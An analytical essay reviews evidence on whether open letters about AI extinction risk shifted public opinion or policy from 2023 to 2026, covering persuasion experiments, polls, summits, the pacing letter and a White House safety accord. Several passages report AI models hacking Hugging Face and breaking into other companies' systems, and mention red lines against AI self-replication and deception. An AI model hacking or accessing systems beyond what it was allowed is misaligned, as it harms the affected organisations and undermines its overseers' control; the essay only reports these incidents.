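In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that campaigns for public awareness of extinction risk, showed each of seven groups of 50 Americans one media item. Two of the items were television interviews in which Stuart Russell and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued for a pause. Afterwards the groups' average estimates of the chance that AI would cause extinction had risen by 4 to 11 points, and their concern by 0.7 to 1.5 points on a 0-to-10 scale. An essay in Time calling for a complete shutdown of AI development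 produced the 11-point rise.

These are probably overestimates. There was no control group, and participants who answer the same question twice within minutes can guess how the researchers expect their answers to change. The researchers also didn't check whether the change lasted a week.

A randomised experiment avoids the first problem. Johanna's *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk* describes a master's project at Oxford that randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to four groups. Three groups read a fearful, hopeful or mixed article about catastrophic AI risk, and the fourth read none. Of those who read the fearful article, 9% called the risk "extremely high", compared with 2% of those who read no article. If the groups were equal in size, that is a difference of about 20 people out of 300.

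The fearful article also raised support for a six-month pause the most. All three articles raised support for regulation by a federal agency. The hopeful one raised it slightly more than the others, but the difference could be due to chance. Readers found the fearful article less credible, and the hopeful one left them more confident that regulation would work. This gives organisers a reason to include a workable proposal, as the Venice text does. However, the experiment used only one article per tone, so something other than tone could explain the differences. Johanna also admits to testing too many things without firm hypotheses.

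In March 2026, Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard on the argument that superintelligence would kill everyone, then debated it with the physicist Greg Kestin and took questions. Kestin and Soares polled the audience before and after the event and could match 89 people's answers. The average estimate of the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Agreement with the extinction statement rose from 93% to 96%, or by about three people.

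An hour with a committed speaker moved the average estimate by only 6 points, and 61% of the audience didn't change their estimate. Most people who attend such an event are already worried, so their estimates had little room to rise. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. This fits the expectation that letters become less persuasive as more people know about the worry. But the numbers are tiny, there was no control group, and the speaker co-wrote the study.

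In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) studied which messages would motivate people to act, rather than what people believe. They wrote 18 short messages on six themes and showed them, four at a time, to 1,063 Americans. Participants picked the messages most and least likely to make them sign a petition or contact a representative. Messages about jobs and children did best. Messages about existential risk came last overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups.

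This result doesn't contradict the finding that fearful articles raise support for a pause. A forced choice ranks messages against each other, so one must come last even if all of them persuade. Respondents also only predicted what would make them act. Several of the researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, which advocates talking about everyday harms. With just three messages per theme, one weak message can lower the whole theme's ranking, as happened with mental health. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that the extinction statement will lead many people to write to politicians.

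### Do extinction warnings distract from present harms?

Critics have argued since 2023 that warnings about extinction distract from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions, fraud and lost jobs. That year a Nature editorial, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The argument assumes that attention is scarce, so paying more of it to extinction leaves less for present harms. Some critics add that talk of all-powerful AI feeds hype and investment.

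*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) disputes the argument that warnings about extinction feed AI hype and so reduce work on present harms. It argues that ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment boom and may also have caused the worry about extinction. Even if the warnings did add to the hype, that would not necessarily reduce work on present harms. The paper does accept that technology executives who resist regulation while promoting self-regulation can distract from those harms.

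The claim that warnings about existential risk distract people from AI's immediate harms can be tested, at least for individuals. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments conducted in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions, about extinction, present harms or the benefits of AI, while a control group read none. Both the readers and the control group then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were and how much impact each would have.

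The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If the headlines also distracted people from present harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen.

| What participants rated about present harms | Study | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
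| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their p-values because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and about three or four of 69 tests would fall below 0.05 by chance.

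Six of the seven effects are increases, but only the first is clearly distinguishable from zero. The one decrease, a drop of 0.42 in the perceived impact of present harms, narrowly misses statistical significance. It is the best evidence for distraction in the data, but it did not reappear in the larger third study. Participants rated present harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

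The simple claim that reading about extinction makes people care less about bias or fraud is probably wrong. The experiments are weaker evidence about attention over months, because they measured reactions straight after people read a few headlines. The conclusion also rests mainly on ratings, which let people score both dangers highly, whereas ministers and funders have to choose between priorities when they set a budget or legislative timetable. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), the finding leaves open whether extinction warnings shift institutional agendas, funding or regulators' attention.

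### Do the signatures persuade?

All of these studies varied the topic, the tone or the medium. Its list of signers sets an open letter apart from other texts, but nobody seems to have published an experiment on AI that compares the same text with and without the names.

The closest evidence on whether the number of signers affects public support comes from YouGov's polls on the pause letter, which Elsey and Moss compare with their own. One of YouGov's three wordings mentioned more than 1,000 signers, and support ranged only from 58% to 61% across all three. This suggests that mentioning the signers made little difference, but the wordings also differed in other ways. In a message test by Trippenbach and colleagues, appeals to consensus about jobs and children did worse than plain descriptions of the risk.

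Who signs a letter may matter more than how many people sign it. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, respondents trusted AI researchers and international bodies most for guidance on AI safety, and companies and their leaders far less. If that carries over to letters, the public gave Geoffrey Hinton's signature on the extinction statement more weight than Sam Altman's, even though journalists may have found Altman's more surprising.

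Climate research offers an analogy. Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, told some of their 10,527 participants that 97% of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening. Participants' estimates of the scientific consensus became more accurate by about 0.47 standard deviations, but their own beliefs about climate change moved by at most 0.10 and their worry by about 0.05. Support for public action did not directly increase. The message worked better on people less familiar with it.

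If the extinction statement worked like messages about the climate consensus, people learned from it that experts are worried, became slightly more worried themselves and barely changed their views on policy. The effect could be larger for AI, because fewer people have settled opinions about it. It could also be smaller, because AI researchers disagree much more than climate scientists do, and a list of signers doesn't show what share of experts agree, as the 97% figure does for climate.

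### From readers to national opinion

Even a persuasive letter's effect on public opinion would be hard to detect in national polls. Suppose a letter raises support for a pause by 5 percentage points among the people it reaches, and it reaches 10% of adults. National support then rises by 0.10 × 5 = 0.5 points, which is smaller than the margin of error of about 2 points in a poll of 2,444 people. Comparing a poll from before the letter with one from after it increases the margin to about 2.8 points, because both polls contain sampling error. Reducing that margin to 0.5 points would take roughly 77,000 respondents in each poll.

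The assumed reach of 10% may be too high for some texts and too low for others. Trippenbach and colleagues found that worldwide Google searches for "AI extinction" peaked when the extinction statement came out but stayed very low throughout. There were almost no searches for "AI regulation" until August 2025, when the press reported the suicide of a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot. Many more people will have seen a headline about the extinction statement than searched for the subject, but reading a headline is weaker exposure than reading an article or hearing an hour-long talk.

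A flat poll therefore doesn't prove that a letter failed. The same arithmetic also makes it hard to attribute a large swing to a letter. A statement that reached half of all adults would have had to move them by 22 points to produce the 11-point rise in the Quinnipiac poll on its own. That is twice the largest average shift that the Existential Risk Observatory measured minutes after people finished reading.

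## What happened in the press and in government

A statement that persuades few members of the public could still influence politicians. Organisers usually argue that a statement had this influence by listing what governments did afterwards. When the six months requested in the pause letter were up, the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) pointed to a stronger draft of the EU's AI law, hearings in the US Congress and emergency meetings at the White House. All of these followed the letter, but the timing alone does not show that the letter caused them.

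A statement should get credit for an outcome only if it came before the outcome, officials cited it or repeated its words, they gave it as a reason for what they did, and no other event explains the outcome equally well. Few outcomes pass all four tests. Failing them doesn't prove that a statement had no effect, because ministers don't always say what influenced their decisions.

The Italian data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on 31 March 2023, two days after newspapers began covering the pause letter, but the reasons it gave were unrelated to the letter. ChatGPT had leaked some users' data on 20 March, and the authority saw no legal basis for training the model on personal data.

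### Counting mentions

Counts of news articles or parliamentary speeches could show whether a statement drew attention to AI risk, but no published count appears to isolate the effect of any of these statements. Stanford University's AI Index counted 1,247 mentions of AI in legislative proceedings around the world in 2022 and 2,175 in 2023, a rise of 74%. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, which could also explain the rise.

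For *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected 31,252 articles from six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. That period includes both of the major 2023 statements, but the study compares coverage by country and political leaning, not before and after an event. The press wrote most about socioeconomic and environmental risks, which is relevant to the complaint that attention to extinction crowds out attention to present harms. The sample omits paywalled articles, which probably include much of what officials read.

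A better count would track articles about extinction as a share of all AI articles. Suppose newspapers publish 1,000 articles about AI in the week before a statement and 2,000 in the week after, and the number that mention extinction triples from 20 to 60. At the old share of 2%, the growth in AI coverage alone would have raised that number to 40, so the statement could account for about 20 of the 60.

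Coverage can also change what a statement seems to ask for. ABC7's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) was one of the headlines that overstated the pacing letter's request. A politician who knows a letter only from its headlines may reject something its signers never proposed.

### What governments did in 2023

The pause letter's main request failed, as no company paused. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute conceded in *The Pause Letter* (2024) that companies had, if anything, sped up. Max Tegmark has said that he never expected a pause, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, told the institute that he had supported the letter to make experts' growing fears known. People whose request has failed have an obvious reason to say they wanted something else, and in March 2023 the institute had argued that companies would like a pause.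 But the early signers interviewed that spring gave much the same reason as Tallinn, so it is fair to judge the letter by the attention it got.

The clearest official response came from a dozen members of the European Parliament working on the EU's AI Act. In an open letter published on 17 April 2023, they called some of the pause letter's statements alarmist but agreed that powerful AI needed political attention. They promised rules for such systems within the act and asked Joe Biden and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, to convene a global summit.

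These politicians were already thinking about powerful AI because of ChatGPT, but it was the pause letter that prompted their reply. The case that the letter influenced the law itself is weaker, because EU governments had already put general-purpose AI into their own version of the act in December 2022.

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, responded to the extinction statement by saying the government was "looking very carefully at this". On 7 June, eight days after the statement's release, he announced that Britain would host a summit on AI safety. Twenty-eight countries signed the summit's declaration at Bletchley Park that November.

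The statement may not have led to the summit, despite the timing. On 24 May, six days before the statement, Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and his office's summary of the meeting already mentioned existential threats. All three executives then signed the statement. Both the summit and the statement may have resulted from the same people giving the same warning in private and in public.

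Von der Leyen went further than Sunak. In her annual address to the European Parliament in September 2023, she quoted the extinction statement and used it as a reason to propose an international panel on AI, modelled on the one for climate change.

Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, sees the same speech as evidence of distraction. Kayser-Bril writes that European Commission documents from as late as 2021 never listed societal collapse among the risks of AI. Von der Leyen then adopted the language of extinction, praised the voluntary rules American companies had accepted and, a few months later, pushed to water down the AI Act.

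But the dates don't fit this account well. The European Parliament passed the act, including its rules on discriminatory and other high-risk uses, in March 2024. The Commission's main proposal to delay those rules came in November 2025, more than two years after the speech, and its stated purpose was to make European companies more competitive.

In the United States, seven companies agreed to voluntary safeguards in July 2023. O'Brien and Miller of the Associated Press reported that the agreement came amid a surge of investment in generative AI that had brought both fascination and concern. Biden's executive order in October went further and required developers to share safety test results. His deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that a *Mission: Impossible* film whose villain is a rogue AI had added to the president's worries.

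ChatGPT and GPT-4 are probably the main reason governments acted on AI at all in 2023, but they are a poorer explanation of why extinction came up. Trying a chatbot may make someone worry about cheating, false information or their job, but it is unlikely to convince them that humanity could die out. That idea had to come from experts, and the two statements were among their most visible expressions of it. Private meetings and Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google also helped, but there is too little evidence to determine how much each contributed.

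### Official uses of the IDAIS red lines

*Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, the organisers' account of the March 2024 meeting in Beijing, mentions no promise by any Chinese official to adopt the five IDAIS red lines.

The official text closest to the Beijing red lines is the Seoul Ministerial Statement of 22 May 2024, which 27 countries and the EU signed ten weeks later. China did not sign it. The statement's list of severe risks includes AI that replicates and adapts "without explicit human approval or permission", while the wording in the Beijing red line on replication is "without explicit human approval and assistance". Both texts also mention deception.

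The wording is close enough to make IDAIS a plausible source. But researchers who test AI systems for dangerous abilities were already using the term "autonomous replication and adaptation" in 2023, so the ministers could have got the idea elsewhere. The ministers also treated these abilities as risks that might need thresholds, whereas the scientists had wanted to prohibit them.

No Chinese government document appears to adopt the five red lines as a list. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, from September 2025, includes a principle on preventing loss of control, which fits the red lines but is too general to trace to them. Ya-Qin Zhang's claim that governments had used the IDAIS statements as a reference may still be true of internal documents.

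### The 2025 statements

The most detailed response to the superintelligence statement is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues quote the statement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* and describe how its prohibition could work in practice. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> would need approval and monitoring.

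Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, four times the limit under the proposed ban. Inspectors would track AI chips, and nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 high-end H100 chips outside monitored facilities. The draft shows that researchers can turn a one-sentence demand into a proposal a government could debate. But Scher and colleagues already wanted such a halt, and they write that the political will does not yet exist.

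Among legislators, Senator Bernie Sanders has come closest to doing what the statement calls for. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that he proposed a ban on superintelligence and arranged a briefing for senators in September 2026. People had argued for such bans before October 2025, so the resemblance alone doesn't show that he got the idea from the statement.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines set governments a deadline of the end of 2026, which they will almost certainly miss. The most relevant progress, described in *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), came in September during the opening week of the UN General Assembly, when Finland and Norway led 22 countries in adopting a declaration that AI must stay under human control. About a ninth of the UN's members adopted it, and it states a general principle rather than the clear and verifiable prohibitions the call had asked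 for. That same week, Donald Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI, so a deal would lack the United States, where most of the leading developers are based.

The UN's scientific panel on AI also warned that week, after a hacking incident, that safeguards were "unravelling". The General Assembly had created the panel a month before the red lines call came out, so the call did not lead to its creation.

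### The pacing letter and its rivals

The pacing letter is hard to judge mainly because it appeared a week after OpenAI disclosed, on 21 July 2026, that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) and CGTN (2026) describe other events that had already raised concern. RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026) covers the dispute that broke out in September.

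| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic reveals that its unreleased Mythos model can find and exploit long-hidden software flaws |
| Early June | Trump orders agencies to work with companies on finding and fixing software vulnerabilities |
| 4 June | Anthropic calls for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the Hugging Face hack |
| 28 July | AI company employees publish the pacing letter |
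| Early September | Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic and accuses AI companies of "gambling with our lives" |
| 12 September | Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposes an industry-wide slowdown |
| 14 September | Trump calls fears of an AI takeover a hoax |
| 18 September | Chatbot subscribers sue four companies over the slowdown proposals |
| 21–23 September | World leaders debate AI at the UN |
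| 29 September | Trump and six companies sign a safety accord |

The companies' support for the letter is weak evidence that it influenced them, because at least part of the influence ran from the companies to the letter. OpenAI endorsed it, saying in a statement that thezvi reproduces that the world will at some point need to pace AI progress. But according to Axios, Sam Altman told reporters that his company had helped shape the letter's language and that he had talked with White House officials about the need to slow down. Anthropic had called for a pause mechanism nearly eight weeks earlier.

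Lawmakers who wanted action mostly cited the incidents. FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* (2026) reports that ten members of the House of Representatives, from both parties, asked for legislation because of the disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. They noted that OpenAI had taken about a week to realise that its model had hacked Hugging Face. One of the ten, the Democrat Ted Lieu, had signed the extinction statement in 2023, but the group based its request on the incidents. After the hack, another Democrat, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted to add rules on containing AI models to a bill called the FRONTIER Act, as Kelley reports in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026).

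Coxon's resignation explains the alarm in September better than the pacing letter does. His post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios, and the alarm grew when Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone. Amodei's proposal came within days, when the letter was already more than six weeks old.

At the UN, Secretary-General António Guterres called for the "responsible pacing" of AI, and he may have taken the word "pacing" from the letter. The letter's organisers had chosen it deliberately, and it is a less obvious word than "pausing" or "slowing". But Altman was also using it, so Guterres could have picked it up elsewhere.

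### The White House accord

Trump dismissed the warnings on 14 September and signed a safety accord 15 days later with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Under the accord's four layers, companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, set up an internal team to check that the controls work, hire an external auditor and have an independent board committee oversee all of this (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding.

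Under one clause of the accord, companies should ensure that their models do not hack or access systems in unintended ways. Mascellino connects this clause to the disclosures by three signatories. None of the four layers provides the tools for slowing down that the pacing letter requested. External audits could one day help verify a slowdown, but the accord is better evidence that the hacks had influence than that the letter did.

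In December the companies agreed on dates. In *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, Stan (2026) reports that each company must form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies also aim to hold a board committee meeting by then. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

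Much of the 2026 accord resembled what companies had promised the Biden administration. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) already included internal and external security testing before release. The accord added deadlines and board oversight, but the federal government was still relying on companies' promises after three more years of open letters.

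### Lawsuits and share sales

The most explicit use of the pacing letter is in a lawsuit against AI companies. Four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in federal court in California, alleging that the companies broke antitrust law by agreeing to slow down, and that this made their subscriptions less valuable. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs date most of the coordination to 12 September, when rival executives publicly agreed with Amodei's essay, but argue that it began to take shape with the letter in July.

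The letter looks like the weaker part of the plaintiffs' case. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) notes that they don't object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, and the letter was a request to the government. Since a Supreme Court ruling in 1961, US antitrust law has generally protected competitors who petition the government together. Even an unsuccessful suit could make company lawyers more cautious about the next letter, especially if it includes promises between companies.

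The MisAnthropic Statement had a more immediate target, Anthropic's share sale, which went ahead the day after the statement came out. The Associated Press reported that the shares closed 17% up. That price doesn't show whether the statement put off some investors, since nobody knows how the shares would have traded without it. The statement also came too late to change the terms of the offering, which was about to close.

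### Did the Overton window move?

In 2023, officeholders were willing to talk about the risk of extinction from AI but did not support stopping its development. Sunak meant his message to reassure people, and the European legislators who answered the pause letter distanced themselves from its tone. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired a hearing with Altman that May, rejected a pause, arguing that the rest of the world would not wait.

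By September 2026 a US senator was proposing to ban superintelligence, the UN secretary-general wanted to pace AI development, and the presidents of Finland and France were pressing for stronger controls. Amodei and Altman briefed the Security Council. None of them had to fear looking ridiculous abroad for raising the subject, so the range of acceptable debate has widened. It is less clear that the statements caused this, because AI systems had also become far more capable in the meantime, and some had broken into other companies' computers.

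The subject also became more partisan in Washington. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) describes how Trump grouped warnings about AI with climate change and the investigation into his links with Russia. His adviser David Sacks blamed a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex". Backing a slowdown may therefore have become riskier than in 2023 for a Republican who needs Trump's support, although three Republicans still signed the House letter asking for guardrails.

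The warnings seem to have made Trump more vocal about a policy he already had. His posts came two days after Amodei's essay, and he attacked Amodei personally, so critics can reasonably argue that alarm provoked his resistance. But he had scrapped Biden's order on his first day back in office, long before the superintelligence statement or the pacing letter, and Basu describes him as having favoured faster AI development from the start.

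Opponents of restrictions can organise letters too. Willison (2026) discusses an open letter defending open-weight models that came out shortly before the pacing letter and that Anthropic did not sign. Officials can now cite a list of respected names on either side of at least some of these questions.
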